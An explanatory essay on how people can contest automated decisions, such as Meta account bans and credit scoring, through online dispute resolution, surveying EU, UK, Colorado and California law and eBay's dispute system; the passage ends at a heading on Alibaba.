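# Contesting AI decisions at scale through online dispute resolution

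## Contesting a decision and resolving disputes online

Online dispute resolution (ODR) uses software to settle disputes by guiding the parties, negotiating, mediating or deciding, with or without human help. It developed around online shopping, where a buyer and a seller in different countries might disagree over a sum too small to justify a lawsuit. Organisations now also use software to decide whether a post stays up, whether an account stays open, whether an insurer pays, and who gets a benefit or a loan. These decisions are automated whether a program makes them alone or an employee mostly follows its output. Some of the people affected want to contest the decision, which means challenging it and asking for a change. ODR is one possible way to handle large numbers of these challenges.

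### The steps of a contest

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost access to Facebook and Instagram when Meta closed her accounts without warning, including a Facebook profile she had kept for two decades. The Canadian Press and CBC News reported the case, and SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) brings their reporting together. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", and she never learned which rule. She appealed, and within minutes Meta told her that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. She could reach only chatbots, which could not fix the problem. Meta did not answer The Canadian Press's questions directly, so it remains unconfirmed whether a person or a program removed the accounts, though the speed of the appeal suggests a program.

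A contest would ideally run differently. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, sets out six steps. The person discovers a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, and considers whether a challenge is worthwhile. They then argue for a change, the operator's system may answer with a justification, and somebody adjudicates. (Adjudication means that a third party decides, as opposed to the parties agreeing; Diakopoulos argues that AI systems should not referee these contests themselves.)

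Ault's case failed at the explanation stage, but other Meta users got slightly further. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband to nearly a million followers, learned that her offence was categorised as "fraud and deception" but could not work out what she had done, according to a New York Times report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026). Jo Elvin, a newsletter writer, learned that a Story from 30 July had supposedly promoted drug use, but she had to file her appeal before she could see the post, as she recounts in Elvin (2026), *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth*.

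These gaps matter because people need to know what they are disputing. Diakopoulos separates an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons why it is acceptable. If a bank refuses a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant's debts are too high relative to income. The justification might be that lending to someone with that much debt would break the bank's responsible-lending policy. The applicant can challenge the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figures, or the justification by citing a fair-lending rule that should override the policy. Ault could do neither because she had no facts to correct and no rule to dispute.

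The next stage is review, which can be internal or external. Ault and Hanson both appealed internally, asking the organisation to reconsider its own decision. An external review is carried out by a body independent of that organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that often the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is through more AI. Meta disputes that this makes things worse. Its spokesman said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that an older tool had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, as 凤凰网科技 also relays. Even if those figures are right, they describe first decisions, not how well appeals catch the remaining mistakes. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the board, which Meta set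 up to review its moderation, has voiced "due process concerns" about account bans.

Diakopoulos's sequence ends with the resolution, but a person who wins still has to get the account restored, the money paid or the record corrected. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) advises people to treat implementation as a separate stage and to keep up the pressure after they win. The study examined 43 real contests over AI systems and found that few proceeded linearly. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the channels for complaint, withheld information, or made small concessions and delayed. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, including lawsuits and public campaigns, so their findings apply better to determined challengers than to a user who presses a button and gives up.

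### What online dispute resolution involves

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, produced the standard description of an ODR procedure in its *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016). A claimant files a notice giving the grounds of the claim and any solution they propose. The administrator, who runs the platform, passes it to the other side, and the two negotiate directly through the platform. If they do not settle within a reasonable time, or the other side never replies, the administrator appoints a neutral, a person who talks to both sides and tries to help them settle. If this facilitation also fails, the case can move to a final stage, which is commonly adjudication, though UNCITRAL left its form open.

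Many designers add a diagnosis step before negotiation, as Dennis does in *UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, a set of slides on the Notes. Diagnosis is typically an online questionnaire that identifies the type of problem and shows the claimant the usual solutions. The full sequence is then diagnosis, negotiation, facilitation and adjudication. Both eBay and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal built systems that roughly follow this pattern.

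UNCITRAL wrote its notes for low-value, cross-border sales and service contracts, so they only partly fit disputes with an automated decision-maker. A buyer and a seller can split a refund, but a user and a platform have less to negotiate when the question is whether an account broke a rule. They could still bargain over a warning in place of a ban, or time to download photographs. Diagnosis and adjudication therefore probably matter more in these disputes than negotiation does. Independence is a harder problem. UNCITRAL advises administrators to disclose any relationship with a particular vendor, but in Ault's case Meta wrote the rules, applied them and ran the appeal.

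International standards may not cover this kind of arrangement soon. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) treats complaint systems inside marketplaces and social media as a separate class, with very high volumes of small disputes and mostly non-binding outcomes. The submission describes the operator's active role as a threat to impartiality. Yet it recommends that UNCITRAL not address these systems, because consumer law differs so much between countries and earlier attempts had gone badly. One of its examples is the European Union's ODR platform for consumers, which closed in 2025 after limited uptake.

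### Carrying messages, advising and deciding

People in the field often call technology the "fourth party" to a dispute, alongside the two sides and the neutral. The term covers tools that do very different jobs. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on online alternative dispute resolution* (2024), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, distinguish tools such as messaging and video calls, which leave all planning and deciding to people, from AI tools that can plan a strategy or make a decision. Taborda (2023), in *Technology and the Future of Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) Platforms*, written for the UN's trade and development body, also describes a middle case, in which software structures a negotiation with standard messages designed to bring the sides to a settlement. He uses the word "controversial" for systems that use precedent and the parties' positions to propose a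 solution with no human involved.

Software can carry messages, advise the parties, or decide, and a single procedure may use it in all three ways. Ault's chatbots carried messages and perhaps gave advice, but whatever closed her appeal made a decision. Whether software is advising or deciding also depends on what people do with its output. A proposed settlement is advice if either side can refuse it and get a hearing from someone else. It is close to a decision if a party who refuses it has no other recourse, or if the employee who signs it off almost never disagrees. CEPEJ wants providers to tell the parties what an AI tool does and whether it helps resolve the case. It also insists that nobody should lose access to a court by using an online procedure.

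### The capacity problem

Human review of every contest sounds like the obvious safeguard. Its cost depends on the number of decisions, the contest rate (the share of decisions that people contest) and the time each review takes:

hours of review = decisions × contest rate × hours per review

In a hypothetical example, an organisation makes 100 million decisions, people contest 1% of them, and a human reviewer needs 20 minutes for each contested decision. The million reviews would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for about 208 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each. A large platform could afford this, since it averages 12 seconds of human time per original decision.

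But if people challenged 10% of the same 100 million decisions and each review took two hours, which is a guess at what a benefit claim with medical papers might need, the reviews would require 20 million hours, or 12,500 reviewers. Making appeals easier to find and use will tend to raise the contest rate, and so the workload. Software can reduce the time per case by collecting documents and identifying the point in dispute before a reviewer opens the file, and it can take over some of the reviews. An organisation can save as many hours by hiding the appeal button, which is one reason to be wary of a low contest rate.

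### From harm to complaint

A low contest rate also has a more ordinary cause, which is that most people who suffer a wrong never complain to whoever is responsible. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience has been injurious, blaming is attributing the injury to someone's fault, and claiming is telling the person or organisation at fault and asking for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects it, in whole or in part, and a delay that the claimant takes for resistance counts as rejection. In the paper's example of asbestosis, shipyard workers had taken it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and compensation claims began only when they came to see this as a problem.

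Elvin's story follows the same path on a small scale. The audience for her Instagram Stories fell from at least 10,000 to around 800, and she wondered at first whether she had become boring. She had noticed the change but did not yet know that anyone had caused it. Ault did not have this problem, because a closed account is obvious. But people may never learn that a platform demoted their post, an insurer quoted them a higher price or software ranked their job application 400th.

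Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, put numbers on the later part of the path. In January 1980 researchers telephoned about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts and asked about problems over the previous three years, mostly ones worth $1,000 or more. For every 1,000 grievances they found:

| | All types | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
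| Asked the other side for redress | 718 | 857 | 294 |
| Met resistance | 449 | 201 | 216 |
| Used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 |
| Went to court | 50 | 38 | 8 |

Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans were ready to seek redress when the stakes were substantial, but their figure of 718 comes from a count that starts with people who had already named a problem and blamed someone for it. Felstiner and his co-authors hold that most drop-out happens at these early stages, where a survey of perceived grievances cannot detect it. The $1,000 threshold also excluded the small losses that people are least likely to pursue.

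The discrimination column is probably the closest guide to many automated decisions. Miller and Sarat suggest that so few people in it asked for anything because looking for another job or home is easier than fighting over the last one, people who complain risk being seen as troublemakers, and many were unsure whether the law covered their case. Much of this applies to someone rejected for a job or a loan by a scoring system. The country may matter less than the kind of problem. Herbert Kritzer, a scholar of law and politics, later found broadly similar rates of claiming, lawyer use and court action across countries for similar problems, according to *Kritzer on Complaining & Claiming*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably.

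Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms which make the last steps of a dispute easier mainly help people who have already got through the first ones, and so may widen inequality. ODR could have the same effect, because a better appeal form does not help an applicant who does not know that software rejected them. Unlike the shipyards, operators of automated systems can record every decision and notify each person affected. People would not learn from the notice that the decision was wrong, but they would know there was a decision to question.

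### Four tests and the evidence for them

Any procedure for contesting automated decisions has to do reasonably well on fairness, speed, degree of automation and value for oversight. Procedural fairness means that people get notice, a hearing, reasons and a neutral decider. Outcome fairness means that the results are correct and do not differ between groups without good reason. A procedure can have one without the other, and Meta's claim of 13% fewer errors concerns only outcomes.

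Speed should be measured from the complaint to the remedy, since a quick refusal is worth little to someone with a good case. The degree of automation means which tasks software does at each stage, and whether a person with the authority to change the result can step in. More automation makes it affordable to handle large numbers of disputes, but it may make the process less fair.

Disputes have value for oversight if they help anyone, from the operator to a regulator, find out how well the decision system works. An overseer would most like to know the error rate, the share of all decisions, contested or not, that are wrong. The obvious statistic to take from disputes is the overturn rate, the share of contested and reviewed decisions that reviewers reverse. The two rates can differ widely because many people drop out before complaining, and they don't do so at random. A random audit, which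 checks a random sample of all decisions, measures errors more directly.

No single kind of evidence covers all four tests. Legal texts establish what a person may demand and from whom, but not whether anyone receives it. Operating records from platforms and tribunals are the best source on volumes, times and overturn rates, but they cover only people who complained and often come from the organisation under scrutiny. Field studies that compare online with ordinary procedures can show what moving online changes, if the people and cases in the two groups are alike. Researchers can study perceived fairness through experiments that vary one feature at a time, such as whether a person or a program decides. But the participants usually have no account or benefit of their own at stake, and a procedure that feels fair can still produce wrong results.

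Tests of AI adjudicators measure how often a system matches human decisions or a known right answer, usually on case files that someone has already organised. Case histories trace a failure from the first bad decision to the remedy, including what the organisation did under pressure. Case histories cannot show how common such failures are, because people write about failures more often than about systems that worked.

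Much of the older evidence concerns disputes between two people or two firms. Findings about the convenience of filing online probably also apply to disputes with an automated decision-maker. Settlement rates apply less well, because a seller may settle to protect its reputation with buyers, while a platform with millions of users has little reason to bargain with one of them.

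## Legal rights to contest automated decisions

Several legal systems now give people a right to contest some automated decisions. The European Union's dates from 2018, the United Kingdom rewrote its version in February 2026, and laws in Colorado and California are due to take effect in January 2027. They differ over which decisions they cover and how much a person can demand, but nearly all of them send the challenge back to the organisation that made the decision. This was the position in early December 2026:

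| Law | Who holds the right, and when | Human review | Reasons | Who can act from outside | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Data protection authority or court | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone who considers that a decision based on a high-risk AI system harmed their health, safety or rights | No | Yes, on request | Market surveillance authority | Formally applies since August 2026, but its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear |
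| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | As under the GDPR, if no human had meaningful involvement | Yes, on request | Yes | Data protection regulator or court | Applies since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consumers, employees and job applicants, after an adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" | Yes, within 30 days | Attorney general only | Due 1 January 2027 |
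| California privacy regulations | Consumers, when a business automates a significant decision | Only if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Yes, on request | Privacy agency or attorney general | Due January 2027 |

### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from making a decision about a person by automated means alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply where the person consents, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it. An organisation relying on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as often happens with benefits and taxes, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify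 them.

The GDPR does not spell out how contesting a decision should work. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that guidance on the GDPR points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, without specifying how to carry one out.

The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, since an organisation might have an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had rights only against the lender, even though only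 SCHUFA could explain the score. The ruling does not help someone whose lender treats the score as one consideration among many, and a person who gets a score corrected still has to go back to the lender for the loan.

In February 2025 the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on how companies must explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her finances as inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the material to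 the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interest against hers.

That kind of explanation helps less when the decision was wrong. Computer scientists call a list of changes that would reverse a model's prediction a "flipset", and Lyons and colleagues point out that it assumes the original decision was correct. An applicant who learns that another €200 of monthly income would have secured the contract knows what to aim for, but if the company had her income wrong, she needs to see the figure it used.

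Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide by Agent Liability EU, explains that the article applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even when a human took part. These systems include those used for hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to human review or a new decision, so someone who wants either still needs the GDPR or another law.

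It is also uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published nine days earlier postponed much of the Act but did not mention Article 86. The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did delay until 2 December 2027 the rules that define which of these systems are high-risk. A rejected job applicant may be able to demand an explanation today, but it seems to me no less plausible that the applicant must wait until the definition applies, because no such system is legally high-risk before then.

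The amendments also generally exempt high-risk systems already in use when the delayed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might therefore never owe an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Enforcement is also behind schedule. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had still not appointed all the authorities responsible for supervising these systems.

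### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they put safeguards in place. They must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards mostly let people complain after a decision has been made. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. While the bill was before Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it removed people's general right not to have computers make significant decisions about them.

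The new safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. This is a better test than "solely", because an employee who approves everything does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act also lets ministers make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying that particular arrangements do or do not count. A broad definition of meaningful involvement could exclude a whole class of decisions from the safeguards.

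Draft guidance published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, sets considerably firmer expectations than the wording of the Act. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for an explanation specific to the person. For a loan refusal, this could include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors that the system identified. The reviewer needs authority to change the decision and access to the original facts, and must consider any new evidence. Organisations have one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. They cannot substitute spot checks for this review, because the person must be able to start it.

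Few organisations think the rules on automated decisions apply to them. The ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". In financial services, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. Some of this human involvement is no doubt real, but the ICO found that recruitment tools which employers described as decision support often operated without meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Applicants in those cases had a right to contest the decisions, but employers who thought of their tools as decision support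 would have had no reason to tell them.

### Colorado and California

Colorado avoids part of this problem by considering how much the software influenced the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law replaces an earlier, broader AI law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

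After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. The statute requires the reviewer to have the training and authority to override the decision and to look at the available primary evidence. The reviewer may not simply default to the system's output.

The exceptions limit these rights considerably. Companies owe applicants human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define this phrase, and a company with millions of applicants will be tempted to interpret it in its own favour. The right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can fix a wrong salary but cannot demand a different credit score. The statute excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, exempts many health-care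 organisations from most of its duties, and treats insurers covered by an existing state law on algorithms as compliant. EPIC, a US privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of these systems are exempt and that individuals cannot enforce their rights in court. Only the attorney general can do so, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation.

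California's regulations under its consumer privacy act let consumers opt out of automated decision-making, but a business can avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). Businesses can therefore either handle some cases without the software from the start or review some of its decisions afterwards. Appeals will probably be cheaper for most businesses, because only people with a bad result have a reason to appeal. Unlike an opt-out, however, an appeal requires the person to notice and challenge the decision.

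None of this would have helped Jasmine Ault recover her Facebook account. She lives in Ontario. Colorado's law also excludes content moderation, and the AI Act doesn't list it as high-risk. In the EU, she could have used Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act, which provide for appeals to platforms and to outside dispute bodies.

### The case for an individual right

Most proposals for regulating AI in the United States have relied on systemic measures such as audits and impact assessments, which examine a whole system instead of one person's result. Two American legal scholars argued in 2021 that people should also have an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They start from due process, the legal principle that serious decisions require fair procedures, which governments have long owed their citizens. Because a company that decides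 who gets a job or a loan can affect a person's life as much as an agency can, the scholars would extend due process to companies, in a form that works quickly and for very large numbers of people.

They recognise that this will be difficult. People cannot easily challenge a model that nobody can interpret, reviewers tend to trust machines too much, and a thorough hearing could cost more than automation saved. They look at how existing laws handle contests over private decisions, and sort the procedures by whether the law sets rules, with fixed steps and deadlines, or only a standard such as "suitable measures", which leaves each organisation to work out the steps. They also sort them by whether the law provides only a procedure or also a substantive right, which gives the person grounds to win. Combining the two distinctions produces four types, which they illustrate with four systems.

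The GDPR's right to contest, in Article 22, comes with no set steps and no test for when a decision should change. The US system for online copyright complaints sets out a much more exact procedure. A copyright owner sends a notice and the platform removes the material. The uploader can send a counter-notice, after which the platform restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Because the platform can follow these steps without working out who is right, the system can handle large volumes, but a false notice can also keep lawful material offline for two weeks.

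The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets both substantive rules and exact procedures for disputing credit-card charges. It lists what counts as a billing error. A cardholder has 60 days to object in writing, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Meanwhile, the issuer cannot try to collect the disputed amount. The EU's "right to be forgotten" also sets a substantive rule, requiring a search engine to remove links to information about a person that is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public interest outweighs that person's privacy. But its procedure is loosely defined, and search companies had to devise much of it themselves.

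The credit-card system looks like the best model for automated decisions, because it protects the customer while the dispute is open and defines the grounds for the dispute. The newer AI laws do neither. Colorado requires a reviewer to reconsider a decision but does not define what would make it wrong. If a lender may lawfully refuse anyone it thinks too risky, an applicant can get a careful human review and still have no grounds to win, unless the lender used false data or broke some other law. These laws also generally do not suspend a decision during the review. This may matter little for a refused loan, because there is nothing to suspend, but a benefit claimant could go months without income.

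### Objections and replies

A right to contest puts the burden on the person harmed. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on AI ethics, several of which raised this point. KPMG's Future AI Forum wanted organisations to look for harm themselves instead of waiting for victims to complain. Miller and Sarat's survey supports the objection, since so few respondents with discrimination grievances had asked anyone for redress. The people automated systems treat worst may also be the least able to pursue a claim.

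Some submissions suggested ways to reduce the burden, such as class actions and letting lawyers or community groups act for the person affected. Automatic notice, as Colorado requires, should help too. Keeping individuals involved is also useful even where regulators do their job well, because an auditor who can find that a model makes too many mistakes about part-time workers usually cannot tell, as the applicant can, that her employer reported her hours wrongly. I think the objection is valid against relying on individual rights alone, but their main advocates don't propose that.

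Token human review is a harder problem because it can defeat these rights at two points. If an employee nominally approves each decision, the GDPR or UK safeguards may not apply. If the person affected does get a review, the reviewer may be no more willing than the first employee to disagree with the software. Submissions to the Australian consultation mentioned fatigue, complacency and bias among reviewers, and National Australia Bank worried that human review would make outcomes less consistent.

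Lawmakers have responded mainly by defining the reviewer's job. Colorado's definition and the ICO's draft both require reviewers to have training, authority and access to the evidence. These conditions make a real review possible, but a regulator cannot easily tell from a training certificate whether a reviewer thought about the case. Records of how often reviewers change decisions and how long they spend on each would be more informative. For example, a reviewer who upholds 2,000 refusals in a row at 30 seconds each is probably not considering the individual cases. The ICO wants organisations to record how each review was done, but the Colorado statute requires only the records reasonably necessary to show compliance.

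The third objection is that a faulty system can keep running even after people successfully contest its decisions. If software wrongly rejects 10,000 people and 50 of them win on review, the organisation can correct those 50 decisions and keep using the software. Some faults are also hard for individuals to detect. A woman rejected by a hiring tool sees only her own result, but she would need many other people's results to show that the tool favoured men. Several Australian submissions called for independent oversight and audits for this reason. Benefit scandals in which one faulty method affected thousands of people lend the objection some support.

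A common argument for contestability is that it can expose faults in a system as well as correct individual decisions. The Automated Society Working Group at Monash University told a consultation that without contestability, failing AI systems could go undetected for long periods. The ICO similarly treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of trouble and recommends that organisations monitor them, but the UK's statutory safeguards do not oblige a company that loses one contest to reopen similar cases. Adding such a duty would be simple, but it would make each loss more expensive for organisations and so give them more reason to resist the first claim.

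### Choices the laws leave open

Even a strong right to contest automated decisions needs a procedure. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied came largely from companies and academics, so they are a poor guide to what the public wants. They are more useful as a list of choices that someone has to make before the right can work.

One question is what people may challenge. Australia's draft principle covered the "use or output" of an algorithm, while some submissions wanted to include its design, its training data and the conduct of any humans involved. Most of the laws described above focus on a single result. That keeps reviews short but makes it harder to challenge the design. If an applicant thinks a lender should not consider postcodes, a reviewer who can only check whether the software read her postcode correctly will not resolve her complaint. Deakin University suggested that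 challenges to design might need new institutions through which people could act together.

Another question is who should answer the complaint when one company builds a system and another uses it. Some submissions favoured whoever can fix the problem. Colorado requires the organisation using the software to explain and review decisions, and the developer to supply it with documentation. In SCHUFA, the EU court made the company producing the score answerable as well, if lenders relied heavily enough on the score. A single place to complain would be simpler for the person affected, with the companies sorting out responsibility between themselves.

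Submitters also disagreed about who should review decisions. Internal review is quick, and the organisation can reverse its own decision at once, but Adobe warned that small firms might find it a burden. External review is more independent, but courts are slow and expensive. The Law Council of Australia proposed that disputes with private companies go first to internal dispute resolution and then to an independent regulator. Most submitters who addressed the question assumed a human reviewer. Only a couple considered contesting a decision within the AI system itself or with the help of another AI system.

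The submissions asked for a process that was clear, affordable and easy to reach, but hardly any described what a person would do to contest a decision, and none specified whether they would file a request through a website or by letter. These details matter. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, in which many of the 230 who had appealed against a moderation decision had trouble doing so. They often found no instructions, and some never received a response. Kaminski, a law professor whom Lyons and colleagues also quote, doubts that a company will provide adequate process when its interests differ from its users'.

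### A right without a forum

The laws leave organisations to handle most challenges to their own automated decisions, and outside bodies are not set up to take this on. A data protection authority can investigate whether a lender explained its decision or provided a proper review, but it does not normally decide whether the applicant should have had the loan. A court can sometimes go further, but few people will sue over something as small as a €10 phone contract.

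Colorado budgeted for little outside enforcement of its statute. For the first year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement it, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is 640 hours, at 1,600 working hours a year, or less than four minutes per complaint if 10,000 people complained. The attorney general does not have to hear individual cases and will presumably look for patterns and pursue the worst offenders, which is a sensible use of so little time. But the statute gives people no further appeal if their internal appeal fails.

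Regulators could respond by insisting on better internal appeals, and the ICO's one-month deadline is a start. A large lender could meet that deadline with a few hundred reviewers or, if nobody checks, with software that rejects most appeals before a reviewer sees them. These laws mostly lack an independent body that can take a case for little or no money, obtain the organisation's data, decide whether the result was wrong and order a remedy, perhaps a million times a year. Online marketplaces and tribunals have come closest to that scale, mostly in disputes between buyers and sellers or between neighbours.

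## Operating records of a marketplace and of online tribunals

By the early 2010s, the marketplace eBay and its payment company, PayPal, were handling more than 60 million disputes a year. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that works almost entirely online, closed 6,928 disputes in the year to March 2025. eBay left most of the work to software and had people handle exceptions. The tribunal uses software to collect and route cases, but its employees try to settle them and its members, independent adjudicators, decide the rest. Few of these disputes concerned automated decisions, although eBay's penalties for buyers who did not pay were similar to such decisions, as are the camera-based traffic penalties that people appeal in England and Wales.

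### eBay's staircase

Colin Rule joined eBay in 2003 as its first full-time employee for dispute resolution and ran the system until 2011. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) puts the share of purchases that led to a problem at about 1% and the average amount in dispute at $100. These figures are hard to reconcile with the total of 60 million disputes a year. If that total were 1% of purchases, eBay would have had 6 billion purchases a year, at about $13 each on its $80 billion of annual sales. The total may include PayPal payments on other sites, so it is safest read as an order of magnitude. Even so, the volume ruled out human mediation. A staff of 1,000 mediators would have had 60,000 cases each per year, or less than two minutes per case.

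SquareTrade, an independent company, mediated several million eBay disputes over feedback, the public ratings that buyers and sellers give each other. But it worked outside eBay and could not deal with many other kinds of dispute, so eBay built its own system. Rule designed it in steps, from an online diagnosis of the problem, through negotiation, to a decision by eBay and PayPal. Either side could move the case to the next step at any time. Rule decided against a system that only helped people negotiate, because a seller who already had the money could stall.

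Much of the design aimed to stop disputes from starting or getting worse. A buyer who began to worry after four days might learn that parcels from that seller's area took seven on average. Buyers who did complain chose their reasons from a form, and the software wrote the first message for them, because Rule's team had found that an angry first message usually set the tone for the rest. The seller was the first who could write freely. This arrangement probably helped people settle, but a buyer whose problem did not match the form had to wait to explain it. That delay would matter more to someone contesting a closed account, whose best argument may be one the designers did not expect.

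The process for unpaid items is the closest thing in eBay's records to a contest over an automated decision. A seller reported that a winning bidder had not paid, and the buyer had seven days to say that they had paid, would pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could then end the discussion and give the buyer a strike. eBay automatically suspended buyers who collected too many strikes in too short a time. A buyer could appeal against a strike by filling in a form, and eBay granted every first appeal automatically, without telling buyers that it did so. Staff reviewed only second appeals. Since 98% of appeals concerned a buyer's first strike, staff had only a few thousand to review each year out of millions of cases.

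This corrected mistakes with little effort, and it worked because forgiving the wrong person did little harm. A buyer who really had refused to pay escaped one strike and would probably earn another. An insurer could not pay every first appeal on the same principle. The appeals also didn't show eBay how many strikes were wrong, since every first appeal succeeded whatever the buyer had done.

eBay brought in outside reviewers for disputes over unfair feedback. Car sellers complained that some buyers demanded extra concessions by threatening a bad rating, which could cost a seller more than $1,000 in lost sales. eBay wrote guidelines for when a rating should stop counting and assigned each case in rotation to one of three outside organisations. It used rotation to avoid a known fault in the system for internet domain name disputes, where complainants chose the provider and tended to pick the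 one that ruled for complainants most often. The $130 review fee discouraged sellers from challenging every bad rating and meant that eBay paid nothing. A fee like that would also put off most people with a small claim.

eBay also used disputes to find faults in the marketplace itself. Many concerned who should pay to return an item, so eBay changed the form that sellers used to list goods and made them state their return terms in more detail. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the following quarter. An organisation that makes automated decisions could use complaints in the same way, but eBay had a commercial reason to do so, because each dispute cost it money whoever was right.

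### Did disputes make buyers more loyal?

Rule had to justify the system to executives in dollars. Satisfaction surveys did not help much, because people who won were satisfied, people who lost were not, and eBay could raise the scores by paying more claims. His team therefore looked at what buyers spent, as Rule explains in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012). They took several hundred thousand accounts that were active in a particular month and calculated for each:

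activity ratio = spending in the three months after ÷ spending in the three months before

The ratio was about 108% for buyers who had not filed a dispute that month and 114% for those who had. It was highest, at about 117%, for buyers who had reached an amicable settlement with the seller. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending by more than buyers with no dispute, though Rule's team had expected them to spend less. The exception was buyers whose cases took longer than six weeks. Rule writes in one place that their spending fell and in another that their ratio was lower than for buyers without a dispute, which could mean anything below about 108%.

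Rule calls this a backward-looking A/B test, but these buyers chose whether to file a dispute, whereas an A/B test assigns people to groups at random. Buyers who meant to keep shopping on eBay had a good reason to file, while those who had lost patience with the site could just leave, which would lower the average for buyers with no dispute. The results for settlements and delays have the same weakness. Buyers who settled may have had easier problems and more helpful sellers, and the cases that took over six weeks were probably the difficult ones.

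The analysis also left out sellers, who had to pay the refunds. Rule acknowledges that users rarely saw eBay as impartial, since it set their fees and could suspend their accounts. He had run the system he was evaluating, and by the time he published the results he headed Modria, a company that sold dispute resolution software. These problems don't make the figures wrong, but the figures are weak evidence that a dispute procedure causes people to trust an organisation more. They apply even less to a benefits agency, whose claimants cannot switch to another provider.

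### Alibaba's volunteer juries

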